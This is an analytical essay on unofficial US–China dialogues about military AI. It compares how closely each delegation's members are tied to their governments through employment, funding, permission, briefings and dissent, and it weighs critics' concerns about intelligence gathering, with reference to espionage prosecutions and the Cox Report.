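# Independence and state ties among participants in unofficial US–China talks on military AI

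## What the unofficial talks are and why the makeup of the delegations matters

Since the late 2010s, small groups of Americans and Chinese have met, mostly in private, to discuss military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). The participants do not negotiate for any government. They have compared definitions of an autonomous weapon, debated how reliable a weapon's software should be, and worked through hypothetical crises in which a machine kills someone its operators did not intend to harm.

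The American participants generally have weaker ties to their government than the Chinese participants have to theirs. Most of the Americans are scholars or former officials, who are free to contradict Washington. Many of the Chinese work for, or have retired from, the party-state (China's government and the Communist Party bodies that direct it) or the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Party.

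### Tracks, private capacity and the Chatham House rule

Diplomats sort international talks by "track". Track 1 is official talks between governments. Track 2 is unofficial talks among people outside government, often including retired officials and officers. Track 1.5 talks also include serving officials or officers, who attend in a private capacity, meaning that they speak for themselves and do not commit an employer or a government.

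Track 2 participants also speak in a private capacity, and they often say so. At a public webinar about one of the AI dialogues, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a journalist asked how the two militaries' approaches to AI compared. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at the Hoover Institution, replied that nobody on the panel or in the dialogue could "speak directly for either side's military". Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai specialist in cyberspace governance, described an opinion on how far current AI methods could go as a personal understanding, not a Chinese position.

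Many closed meetings also adopt the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else attended. The rule gives speakers some protection from journalists and other outsiders, but less from colleagues on their own delegation, who heard them speak.

In practice, people draw the lines between tracks loosely. Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, described Track 2 in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) as dialogue between former officials and experts who have no government affiliation. This definition fits the American delegations well enough but is harder to apply in China, where the leading universities and many foreign-policy institutes are public bodies.

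### Where the idea of Track 2 came from

William Davidson, an American psychiatrist, and Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, introduced the term in a 1981 article in the journal *Foreign Policy*. They argued, partly on psychological grounds, that leaders who face an adversary have to look strong at home and prepare for the worst, so official talks can harden the suspicions they are supposed to reduce. Private citizens don't face those pressures, so they can meet informally, ask what the other side fears, try out ideas that no minister could safely raise, and report what they learn to people in power. Davidson and Montville wanted this second track to supplement official diplomacy, not replace it.

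Unofficial talks rest on the assumption that participants can step back from their government's official position, at least during a meeting. That was a bold assumption in 1981, when the obvious adversary was the Soviet Union, whose citizens needed permission to travel abroad.

People who run such talks today tend to make a more practical case. R. David Edelman, a former US official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Hass that the US–China talks on AI rest on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Edelman said serving officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies, while outsiders can explore where policies might overlap and leave governments with "total deniability". Either government can then take up an idea or drop it. This deniability also depends on the participants' distance from government, because a professor's suggestion is much easier to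 disown than a serving colonel's.

### The two series on AI

The better known of the two AI series is the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which Brookings runs with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It grew out of a session on AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum in July 2019. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, said at the 2025 webinar that Brookings afterwards proposed a bilateral dialogue on AI and national security to the center's chairperson, a former vice foreign minister. The first round took place that October.

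By January 2025 the two institutions had held 11 rounds and planned to hold the next on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference that February. They met in third countries, and online during the pandemic. Colin Kahl, who was undersecretary of defense for policy under President Biden, had by then led the American delegation for about two years. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names the talks' two private funders as the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, the philanthropy of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest.

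Before the early rounds of the talks, each side circulated memos, including some on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the series while at Brookings, thought the memos on failures were the most useful. If each side believes the other does not understand the dangers, each has a reason to cut corners on safety and rush its own systems into service. The memos partly removed that reason.

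The delegations also worked through hypothetical crises, some drafted by the Americans and some by the Chinese. When they met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. Schneider wrote scenarios in which an accident could have been either country's fault, and said that even simple hypotheticals could bring people "out of our scripts".

Their main joint publication so far is a glossary of AI terms, released in August 2024. For at least the first six terms, the teams compared definitions that each government's agencies had published, rather than trying to write shared ones. Much of the material in the unofficial experts' glossary therefore came from official texts.

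Kahl credits the dialogue with some influence. Its members agreed early that humans should keep control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed that principle when they met in Lima in November 2024. The timing fits his claim, but Kahl led one of the delegations, and the public record does not show how the idea reached either leader or whether officials would have arrived at it anyway. Meserole said that the two teams chose at the start to stay out of public view and published nothing for the first few years, so most of what outsiders know about the talks comes from the participants.

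Some details of the second series became public in May 2024, when the American defense-technology news site DefenseScoop published *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, about a week after the two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva. Its reporter had spoken to two American participants: Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who asked not to be named. They said that AI was proposed as a topic for the series in about 2018, and that the group then worked on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and later on standards for testing and evaluating military AI. The Americans hoped to finalize those standards in Thailand.

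DefenseScoop did not name the convenor. The most likely candidate is the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private diplomacy organization based in Geneva, which brought together Chinese, American and international experts for two years to draft a code of conduct for AI-enabled military systems. Then in December 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, released *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices*, the product of nearly two years of Track 2 meetings among a similar mix of people.

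Shanahan and the unnamed official described the same sequence, a code of conduct followed by testing standards. The matching topics suggest but do not confirm that these are the same talks. If they are, the Thailand series was not strictly bilateral, since CNAS lists an international delegation with members from Europe, Asia, Russia and elsewhere.

According to DefenseScoop, the American team met Pentagon policy and technology officials before leaving for Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards, so even the more independent delegation was in contact with its own government. DefenseScoop also reported that the unnamed American, recalling an argument about acceptable error rates, said "a Chinese official" had proposed a 75 percent safety level. If that meant a serving official, then what the Americans called a Track 2 meeting was actually Track 1.5. But the American may have been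 using "official" loosely for a retired official or a professor, and outsiders cannot tell which was meant.

### The nuclear dialogues as a comparison

Little has been published about the AI talks, so the best available comparison is an older pair of US–China dialogues on nuclear policy, one held in Beijing and the other in Hawaii. They met 22 times between 2004 and 2019. These were Track 1.5 talks, in which serving officials and officers took part in a private capacity alongside scholars and retirees. The Beijing meeting grew from 29 participants to more than 80.

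Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, and the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, organized the American side. The China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies hosted the talks in Beijing. The US Defense Department funded them through its Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works to counter weapons of mass destruction.

The comparison is useful because the setting was similar. The same two countries were discussing weapons that both regard as highly sensitive, and the Chinese delegation again had closer ties to its state. The talks also lasted fifteen years, long enough for the Americans to notice whether their counterparts' statements changed, and the organizers published reports on what they heard.

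The nuclear dialogues are an imperfect comparison for the AI talks. They were more official, because serving officials took part and the Pentagon provided money. Nuclear weapons also belong only to governments, whereas AI, as Edelman pointed out to Hass, is largely an invention of private companies and universities, so a civilian engineer may have more to contribute to a discussion of military AI than to one about warheads. And the nuclear series ended in 2019, the year the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began, so it cannot show directly how Chinese participants behave now.

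### Official and unofficial talks in 2026

The two governments have meanwhile returned to the subject. Their talks in Geneva in May 2024 achieved little. Hass called them "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI, which the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described as the first under the Trump administration.

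A first session took place in September, within a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi made a state visit to Washington late that month. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's bulletin on the results, listed an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with its next round due in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

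Military AI came up in November, when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As Bessent described it, the agreement goes well beyond the Lima principle, which covered only nuclear weapons. By early December, public reporting had not confirmed that the AI talks due in November took place.

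None of this has made the unofficial talks redundant. The published agenda for the official dialogue does not mention weapons, and the principle that Bessent described does not define a major operation or specify what the human involved has to know or be able to stop. The unofficial groups have spent years on such questions.

There is also no reliable count of those groups. Organizers have no duty to announce a meeting, and both AI series, which are Track 2, had run for years before the public learned much about them. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was still active in June 2026, when Edelman and Xiao presented it together at a United Nations conference in Geneva. CISS calls the dialogue a flagship project, and the CISS delegation met China's ambassador for disarmament affairs on the same trip. The group that met in Thailand planned in 2024 to move on to AI and chemical and biological weapons,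 but it is unclear whether it is still meeting.

Some American specialists doubt that much can happen without Beijing's approval. At a Brookings event in October, the Brookings fellow Kyle Chan said that an official dialogue mattered because it showed a "green light from the top in China", according to *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. Chan was talking about Track 1, but anyone who shares his view has reason to want unofficial Chinese counterparts who are close to the leadership, which is the opposite of what Davidson and Montville had in mind.

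### Unequal independence

Track 2 talks presume that participants on both sides have some independence from their governments, but in these talks the two sides have unequal amounts of it. *State proximity* means how close a participant stands to a government, which depends on who employs and funds that person, who gives permission to attend, who gives a briefing beforehand and expects a report afterwards, and what happens to someone who says the wrong thing. *Participant asymmetry* is the difference in state proximity between the two delegations. It is a difference of degree, since the Americans also brief the Pentagon, but it affects how each side can interpret what the other says. When a Chinese participant defends Beijing's position, the Americans cannot easily tell whether that person believes it, was told to say it, or is just being cautious. When the same person departs from that position,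 it may be a private opinion or a message that somebody in Beijing wanted delivered. The Chinese have a different problem with the Americans, because a former undersecretary may sincerely make a bold proposal that nobody now in office supports.

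## How each side's participants are tied to their governments

A participant's closeness to the state depends on six ties: who employs them, who funds them, whether they need permission to attend, whether they are briefed beforehand, whether they report back afterwards, and what they risk by dissenting publicly. A participant can have some of these ties without the others. For example, a retired general no longer works for the army but may still need its permission to meet foreigners. A professor at a state university may draw a public salary but never speak to an official.

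Employment is the easiest government tie to check. Most of the evidence on briefings and reports comes from the nuclear dialogues and covers the American side much better than the Chinese side.

### Chinese institutions and whom they answer to

*Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (Wheeler 2014), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in Virginia, is a useful guide to the Chinese institutions. It lists the bodies that sent people to unofficial nuclear talks, all of which Wheeler thought had some affiliation with China's national security organizations. The list needs correcting in places, and the PLA has reorganized since, but several of the same institutions still take part in talks with Americans.

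The PLA's research and teaching institutions are the closest to the state. The three relevant here report to the Central Military Commission, the Party-led body that commands the armed forces. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences draft speeches for senior commanders and help write China's defense white papers, so an academy researcher in the talks may have worked on the policy under discussion. The National Defense University trains senior officers and does research. Rear Admiral Yang Yi often led Chinese delegations to mid-level nuclear talks while he directed its strategic studies institute. The National University of Defense Technology, which Wheeler did not list, trains military engineers and develops technology for the PLA, so it has the most obvious expertise in AI of the three.

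Two other bodies act as go-betweens for Chinese officials and Western visitors. Former military officers set up one of them, the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, the Chinese host of the Beijing nuclear dialogue. *Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020) collects accounts of the nuclear dialogues from both countries. In it, Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, recalls that the foundation also arranged for the Americans to meet three senior generals and a vice foreign minister.

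The foundation still does this kind of work. In October 2025 it held a Track 2 security dialogue in Guizhou province with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private American organization. The Americans then met the executive vice foreign minister, representatives of the Academy of Military Sciences and a deputy head of the Party's International Department in Beijing. The International Department handles the Party's relations with foreign political parties and answers to the Party's Central Committee, not to the Foreign Ministry. Nobody from the department is among the named members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

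The other go-between is the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. Xinhua called it China's first non-governmental organization for disarmament when it opened in 2001, but it is non-governmental only in a limited sense. Vice Premier Qian Qichen and a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission attended the opening, where Qian said the association would convey China's "principled stance and policy" to the outside world.

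The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a large research institute in Beijing. Wheeler describes it as reportedly affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Cui Liru, CICIR's president until 2013, later sat on the board of the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington.

Wheeler's 2014 list appears to confuse the China Institute of International Studies (CIIS), the Foreign Ministry's think tank, with the China Institute for International Strategic Studies (CIISS), which has long-standing links to military intelligence. Wheeler describes CIIS as a research institute of the PLA's military intelligence department, though he notes that some American specialists disagreed. A reader who relied on the list could therefore mistake a Foreign Ministry researcher for a military intelligence analyst. Wheeler also connects the Shanghai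 Institutes for International Studies with the Foreign Ministry, but the institute belongs to the Shanghai city government.

University centers are less closely tied to the security agencies, but they are still tied to the state. Tsinghua is a public university, and its Party committee has authority over its president, as at other Chinese public universities. CISS also involves people with foreign-policy and military backgrounds. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, chaired it in the dialogue's early years, and Yao sat on its academic committee in 2020.

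### Officers, diplomats and scholars

People from the same institution can have different ties. Serving officers work for the PLA, and their superiors decide which conferences they attend. An officer can also hold several roles at once. While at the Academy of Military Sciences, Yao joined the nuclear dialogues in a private capacity, traveled with official Chinese delegations to the Pentagon, and reportedly helped draft the 2013 defense white paper. A week after its release, she published an essay defending it against Western critics. Wheeler thought the PLA had picked her as its senior military voice on nuclear policy for American audiences.

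Yao retired in 2016. By 2020 she was a senior adviser to the China Association of Military Sciences and a member of the CISS committee. Public sources do not show whether she still needed permission to meet Americans or reported to anyone afterwards. The same uncertainty usually applies to other retired Chinese officers, so retirement alone does not establish that they are independent of the government.

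Many former Chinese diplomats hold posts in organizations close to the Foreign Ministry. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, advises the council of the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), which conducts unofficial diplomacy and has strong ties to the ministry. CPIFA leads the Chinese side of a separate series of AI talks, in which Cui took part, according to its 2025 notice of the series' third meeting. It is unclear whether the series covers military AI.

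Civilian scholars are the most varied group. Li Bin, a physicist and Tsinghua professor who attended the nuclear talks, once ran the arms control division of an institute in China's nuclear weapons complex and served on China's delegation to the test-ban treaty negotiations. He has also held fellowships at MIT and Princeton and worked at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. A younger specialist in international relations might have none of these connections, but both would appear on a participant list as professors.

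### American employers

Most American participants work outside government, though some of their employers are funded largely by the government. IDA and RAND run federally funded research and development centers, which are nonprofits that work mainly for government agencies. IDA, RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a private think tank, organized the first Beijing nuclear dialogues. Wheeler did his own study in support of an assessment of China's nuclear weapons that Congress had ordered. The Naval Postgraduate School, which ran the Hawaii meetings, is part of the US Navy.

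Judging by employer alone, Brad Roberts was closer to his country's weapons program when he edited *Taking Stock* than Li Bin, who had left China's program for a university. Roberts was then directing a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. He served as a deputy assistant secretary of defense from 2009 to 2013.

The American side has a wider range of institutions. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long criticized US nuclear policy, runs its own Track 2 workshops with Chinese experts. Wheeler's list of Chinese institutions includes no organization that openly opposes Beijing's nuclear policy.

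American participants can also enter government later. In September 2012, seven members of a CSIS working group on US–China nuclear relations went to Beijing for unofficial discussions. One of the group's co-chairs, Elbridge Colby, became undersecretary of defense for policy in 2025. Another member, Ely Ratner, served as an assistant secretary of defense under President Biden. Chinese participants may be talking to a future official, which is one reason for them to take private Americans seriously.

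### Money and permission

The US Defense Department spent about $5 million on the nuclear dialogues over 15 years, according to Roberts, or roughly $230,000 for each of the 22 meetings. Both series ended after the department's Defense Threat Reduction Agency withdrew support in 2019, partly because fewer senior Chinese officers were coming and partly because Beijing would not agree to official nuclear talks. The American scholars and retirees who attended were free to say what they liked, but they could not keep the dialogue going without the department's money.

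Private donors support the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, including meetings that both institutions host, so the delegations differ more in who pays their salaries than in who funds the talks. Published accounts do not cover how the costs are divided or whether Tsinghua adds public money.

Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation is the dialogue's main donor, gave closing remarks at the February 2025 round in Munich. That September, his foundation invited members of both teams to a roundtable on military AI in New York, which US government representatives also attended, according to CISS (2025). Forrest is executive chairman of Fortescue, a mining company that sells most of its iron ore to China, so he has a commercial interest in calm relations with Beijing.

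At the January 2025 webinar, Forrest urged the group to adopt the slogan "no harm to citizens". A later paper for the dialogue by the Brookings scholar Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, proposes ways to rank AI risks in order to protect civilians. The overlap may be a coincidence, since protecting civilians is a basic aim of the laws of war, and Kahl stressed at the webinar that Brookings is committed to independence.

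The nuclear dialogues provide fairly clear evidence that the Chinese side needed official permission to meet. It postponed the 2018 Beijing round and, according to Yao, cited new US sanctions on the PLA's equipment department and its head. Independent scholars would not have had to postpone a meeting because of sanctions on a general. Roberts adds that the Chinese organizers had growing trouble getting approval to meet in Beijing at all. The AI talks have no comparable record, though Xiao Qian of CISS said at the webinar that new sanctions made those meetings harder to hold too. Chinese rules on contact with foreigners are a further form of control.

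Former American officials do not need approval to attend a meeting in Munich, although those who still hold a security clearance have to report foreign travel and contacts. Current government employees do need approval. In July 2025 the Pentagon suspended its staff's participation in think-tank events while it reviewed the practice, so its employees may now face more obstacles to attending than a Tsinghua professor does.

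### Briefings before and reports after

Wheeler reports that Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogues told their American counterparts they held regular coordination sessions before meetings. He treats official review and approval of prepared remarks as normal Chinese practice. Beyond that, he writes, Americans do not know how the Party apparatus monitors, coordinates or controls Chinese participation. He also writes that when the CSIS group met Chinese experts in 2012, the Americans had no idea what official guidance, if any, those experts had received.

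A prepared paper is easier to vet this way than a reply to an unexpected question. The early nuclear meetings relied heavily on formal written papers, followed by questions and answers. Later rounds added small-group sessions and tabletop exercises, in which participants responded to invented events. An official could approve a participant's opening position in an exercise, but could hardly approve every move. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue uses both memos and exercises. It is not known whether anyone outside the Chinese team reviews the memos.

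Xiao said at the webinar that CISS prepares for the AI talks with a pool of nearly 30 experts, not all of whom attend every round, and that the Chinese group holds internal meetings from time to time. She said they meet to learn about the technology and discuss its military uses. They could also use the meetings to agree on a common line, but nothing she said suggests that, and any serious delegation would want to meet before traveling.

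American participants suspected that Beijing tracked unofficial talks more closely than Washington did, partly because of China's long tradition of assigning "barbarian handlers" to deal with foreigners, which Wheeler mentions. That imperial custom is weak evidence about how a modern ministry works. Chinese participants' own descriptions of coordination sessions support the suspicion much better.

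The American side also coordinated with its government, and its arrangements are better documented. Organizers of the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues cleared their plans with the Pentagon's policy office and the State Department. Observers from the Defense, State and Energy departments often sat in. Afterwards the organizers briefed government staff in Washington and at the military commands responsible for the Pacific and for nuclear forces. The Americans similarly arranged Pentagon meetings around the Thailand talks.

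Some participants report back to their governments much less formally. The unnamed former official who spoke to DefenseScoop about the Thailand round said that people like him could go to old colleagues and "basically debrief over a beer". He hoped that the Chinese participants did something similar, and they probably do. Yao writes that the nuclear dialogues improved the advice that participants gave to both governments, and CISS described one purpose of the AI dialogue in 2024 as intellectual support for the official talks.

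Both delegations have contact with officials before and after meetings, but they differ more clearly in how far each government can get its participants to follow one line. Wheeler found that American delegates often disagreed with one another in front of the Chinese, even in sessions meant only to explain US policy. Nobody in Washington kept track of all the unofficial talks. When the Defense Threat Reduction Agency brought experienced American participants together for a workshop in 2008, many had never met. Chinese participants sometimes disagreed among themselves too, but the Americans could not judge how closely those disagreements matched the real debate in Beijing.

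### The cost of public dissent

The risk of punishment for public dissent is the hardest of the six ties to measure, because people who fear it stay quiet and leave no record. In China, Party members who publicly oppose the leadership's policies risk discipline, up to expulsion, and most senior officers, diplomats and university administrators are Party members. Serving officers also risk their military careers. It is harder to predict what would happen to a Tsinghua professor who criticized the PLA's use of AI.

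American participants face less risk from their government than Chinese participants do, but that risk has grown. In March 2025 President Trump revoked the security clearances of several senior Biden administration officials. That November the Pentagon threatened to recall Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, to active duty for a possible court-martial after he appeared in a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders. Retired officers such as Jack Shanahan, who took part in the Thailand round, are subject to the same military law.

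Party politics favors American dissenters, however, because attacking one administration's policy may improve their chance of a job in the next. Chinese participants don't have this incentive because China has no opposition party.

### Sorting the Brookings–Tsinghua participants

CISS and Brookings have never published a full list of the dialogue's members. CISS's reports on individual rounds name speakers and moderators, and the two institutions have also published papers and a webinar by members. The most complete set of names is in CISS's (2024) report on the tenth round, held in Bali in June 2024. CISS's account of the fifth round in 2021 and its 2025 report on the twelfth add more names. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent Chinese affiliations.

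Together, these sources name twelve participants on each side. The table sorts them by employer and past government service, using the latest post found for each person. A year in brackets marks a post that may have changed.

| Main tie | Chinese participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Works for the armed forces or defense department | Zhu Qichao, National University of Defense Technology (2021) | Jackie Kerr, US National Defense University (2024) |
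| Works for an institute reportedly tied to an intelligence service | Liu Chong, CICIR (2024) | None named |
| Former official or officer, now outside government | Fu Ying, former vice foreign minister | John Allen, retired Marine general; Colin Kahl, former undersecretary of defense; Ryan Hass and David Edelman, former White House officials; Cecilia Rouse, former chair of the Council of Economic Advisers; Tucker Hamilton, former Air Force head of AI testing |
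| Scholar at a university or think tank | Xiao Qian, Da Wei, Chen Qi, Sun Chenghao, Dong Ting and Xue Lan, Tsinghua; Lu Chuanying, Tongji University; Qi Haotian, Peking University; Li Qiang, China University of Political Science and Law (2024) | Melanie Sisson and Tom Stefanick, Brookings; Jacquelyn Schneider, Hoover Institution |
| Works for an AI company or industry body | None named | Michael Sellitto, Anthropic (2025); Chris Meserole, Frontier Model Forum (2025) |

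Eleven of the twelve Chinese participants work, or worked when last listed, for public institutions, compared with only one of the Americans. However, nine of those eleven are university scholars, not employees of the PLA or a ministry.

Past service shows the opposite pattern. Half of the Americans are former officials or officers, compared with one of the Chinese. The count is probably too low for both countries, because short biographies omit some roles and job titles don't reveal them. Schneider, listed in the table as a scholar, spent six years as an Air Force officer and later served in the reserves. Da Wei, the director of CISS, worked for many years at CICIR before he moved to university posts. Xue Lan has chaired an expert committee on AI governance that China's science ministry set up.

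The most important case is Zhu, the Chinese project lead in October 2021, who was then deputy director of a defense technology institute at a PLA university. If he was a serving officer, the dialogue's fifth round was Track 1.5, not Track 2. CISS called him a professor and gave no rank, which leaves his status unclear because PLA universities employ both civilians and military personnel. On the American side, Kerr, who moderated a session in Bali, worked for a Defense Department university. Wheeler notes that people often still call a meeting Track 2 when only a few officials attend unofficially, so the label does not guarantee that every participant is a private citizen.

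Job titles in these reports also need checking. CISS's 2025 report on the thirteenth round calls Kahl a former deputy secretary of defense, a more senior job than he held. Lu has changed employers since the Bali round, when he worked at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies.

Public sources identify an employer for all 24 people. They reveal little about who gave each person permission to attend, who briefed them, or who received a report.

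The names are also a small sample, skewed toward people who chair a session or give a speech, because the organizers mostly name those people. Twelve people are fewer than half of the Chinese pool that Xiao described. More than 40 members of the two teams attended the fourteenth round in Munich in February 2026, and CISS (2026) named none of them. In the nuclear dialogues, officers from China's missile force began attending in 2009 as observers in the back row and only later gave presentations, so a list of speakers from their first years would have missed them.

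## The case that the talks favor Chinese intelligence gathering and messaging

Some critics of unofficial talks with China think the difference in state ties favors Beijing. Kenneth deGraffenreid, a former senior US counterintelligence official, argued this in the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Communists Influence U.S. Policy Through Ex-Military Officials*. He said Western countries treat exchanges as free and open discussion, while Beijing treats them as part of a political struggle.

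The argument depends only on the Chinese state being able to call on participants when it wants to, not on every Chinese professor being a spy. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens and organizations to assist intelligence work, so a Tsinghua scholar who comes home from a meeting has little basis for refusing to describe it. American agencies may also ask scholars for help, but those scholars can refuse.

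Critics make three claims, and they need different evidence:

- Chinese participants collect information on American policy, technology and people.
- Chinese participants deliver coordinated messages meant to shape American opinion.
- Beijing uses unofficial talks to avoid official ones.

A dialogue could be worthless to spies and still be a good place to spread propaganda.

### What a talk on military AI could give away

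Participants in unofficial talks are not supposed to discuss classified material, but intelligence services also want information that is not secret. In a 2017 affidavit, FBI agent Stephen Green wrote that China's Ministry of State Security seeks information on policies that might affect China and biographical profiles of foreign politicians and intelligence officers (Green (2017), in *Criminal Complaint*). According to Green, sources can be useful to the ministry even if they have access only to open-source or merely sensitive material.

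Testing is probably the most sensitive technical subject in the AI talks. Much of it is already public. The Pentagon's published directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, and CNAS has published model practices for testing military AI. But the Pentagon does not publish how a particular weapon performed. An American engineer explaining why tests should include bad weather might mention that a target-recognition program kept failing in heavy rain. A Chinese listener would then learn about the weakness and that the Americans knew about it.

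Discussing error tolerances raises a similar problem. If the PLA knew how many mistakes American commanders would accept from a system, it could better estimate when they would trust that system in a war. But both sides tend to reveal information when they argue about numbers. In the dispute over error rates that DefenseScoop reported, the Chinese side gave the 75 percent figure.

Anyone can follow American disagreements over military AI in congressional hearings and think-tank papers. A closed meeting adds some detail, such as which objections a former official takes seriously and which ones they drop when pressed. Americans at the nuclear dialogues revealed a lot of this detail by disagreeing with one another in front of their counterparts.

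Personal contacts are the hardest thing to get from published sources. Over several days of meetings and dinners, a participant might learn who is short of money, who resents a former boss or who expects a job in the next administration, none of which appears in a biography on a think tank's website.

The Chinese were more careful in the nuclear talks. Wheeler describes them as expert at avoiding questions they did not want to answer, and American participants told him the Chinese avoided discussing anything operational. He also found the Chinese side reluctant to send its most knowledgeable and best-connected strategists. This supports the critics' suspicion that the exchange was lopsided, though it does not show which side learned more.

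### Think tanks in espionage cases

The prosecution of Kevin Mallory shows how an intelligence service can use a think tank's name. Mallory, a Mandarin-speaking consultant in Virginia, had held a top-secret clearance until he left government service in 2012. According to Green's affidavit, Mallory told the FBI that a Chinese recruiter contacted him on social media in early 2017 and introduced him to a man who claimed to work for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, a large research institute that belongs to the city government.

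Mallory went to Shanghai in March and again in April. He said he wrote two short, unclassified papers on American policy and received $25,000 for his time and some expenses. So far this resembled both ordinary consulting and unofficial talks, where participants write short policy papers and often accept paid travel.

Mallory's contacts then gave him a device for secret messages and, he said, encouraged him to find a job in the US government. When the FBI searched the device, it found three classified documents, one of them top secret. "Your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid for," he had written to his contact. A jury convicted him in 2018, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2019.

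Green also stated in the affidavit that the FBI had believed since at least 2014 that the Shanghai branch of the Ministry of State Security used academy employees to spot and assess possible recruits, and that intelligence officers had posed as academy staff. The jury did not have to decide whether the FBI was right, and prosecutors did not charge the academy. Green also described the academy as a distinguished institution whose research Chinese policymakers use, which is consistent with the FBI's belief because a real institute makes better cover than a fake one. The academy is separate from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, where Lu Chuanying of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue used to work.

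Similar allegations continued in June 2026, when the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that Chinese military intelligence officers were posing online as staff of private companies or think tanks. According to the Associated Press' *Five Eyes alliance warns that China is targeting personnel* (2026), the officers advertise fake jobs for foreign-policy or defense analysts and then press applicants for non-public information. China called the allegations false, according to Mishra's *Western Intelligence Agencies Flag Chinese Recruitment Scam Aimed At Sensitive Data*.

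In a case closer to unofficial talks, a Michigan grand jury indicted Di Jin, a Chinese citizen, in December 2026 on charges of acting as an unregistered agent of the Chinese government and lying to federal agents. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026), Jin met current or former US officials between 2022 and September 2026 to get information that Chinese intelligence personnel wanted. Prosecutors allege that she used an unnamed Beijing think tank as cover.

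The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese national charged with acting as unregistered foreign agent in US* reports, citing court documents, that Jin first told border officers the think tank had sent her to gather information in Washington. She later told the FBI that Chinese officials had invented the think-tank story and had helped with her business affairs in return for what she learned. She said they had told her before a 2025 trip to put questions about US–China relations to officials she already knew. The friend she said she was visiting in Washington, apparently a retired US official, told investigators he suspected she was an informer. Jin has not been convicted, and her trial is due to start in early 2027.

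If the allegations are true, Chinese intelligence sent someone across the Pacific to ask the kind of question that participants in Track 2 talks routinely ask. This would suggest that Chinese intelligence places some value on informal conversation with former officials.

Two other cases from 2026 ended in guilty pleas, but neither is as close a match. Thomas Pauken, an American journalist, had worked under the direction of Chinese officials for at least seven years, according to court documents cited in *US citizen and journalist charged with acting as Chinese agent* (Magnier, 2026). He pleaded guilty in June to acting as an unregistered Chinese agent. US authorities said he had gathered information on American targets and tried to get into political circles (*American citizen pleads guilty to spying for Chinese intelligence in US*, Fox News, 2026). Jian Zhao, a serving Army sergeant, pleaded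 guilty in November to taking part in a conspiracy to transfer sensitive defense information (*Army sergeant pleads guilty in plot to sell military secrets to China*, Seck, 2026). If Chinese intelligence can recruit soldiers, it has less need to gather information through unofficial talks.

### The Cox Report and the nuclear laboratories

Fears of espionage have ended contact between American and Chinese experts before. From 1994 to 1998, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories held formal exchanges, and the directors of the main American laboratories led their delegations. The work included methods for guarding and tracking nuclear material. Wheeler counts these exchanges as Track 1, so they were more official than any of the AI talks.

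In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate China's acquisition of American technology. In the public version of its report, released in May 1999, the committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced US nuclear warheads, and that it had combined espionage with close reading of unclassified publications and extensive contact with laboratory scientists. The finding about contact with scientists matters most to critics of unofficial talks, because the committee treated ordinary professional conversation as part of a collection effort.

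Yao writes in the volume edited by Roberts that the American side halted the exchanges in 1998 because of the report's allegations. The report did not come out until 1999, but the committee was already at work in 1998 and suspicion of the laboratories was growing.

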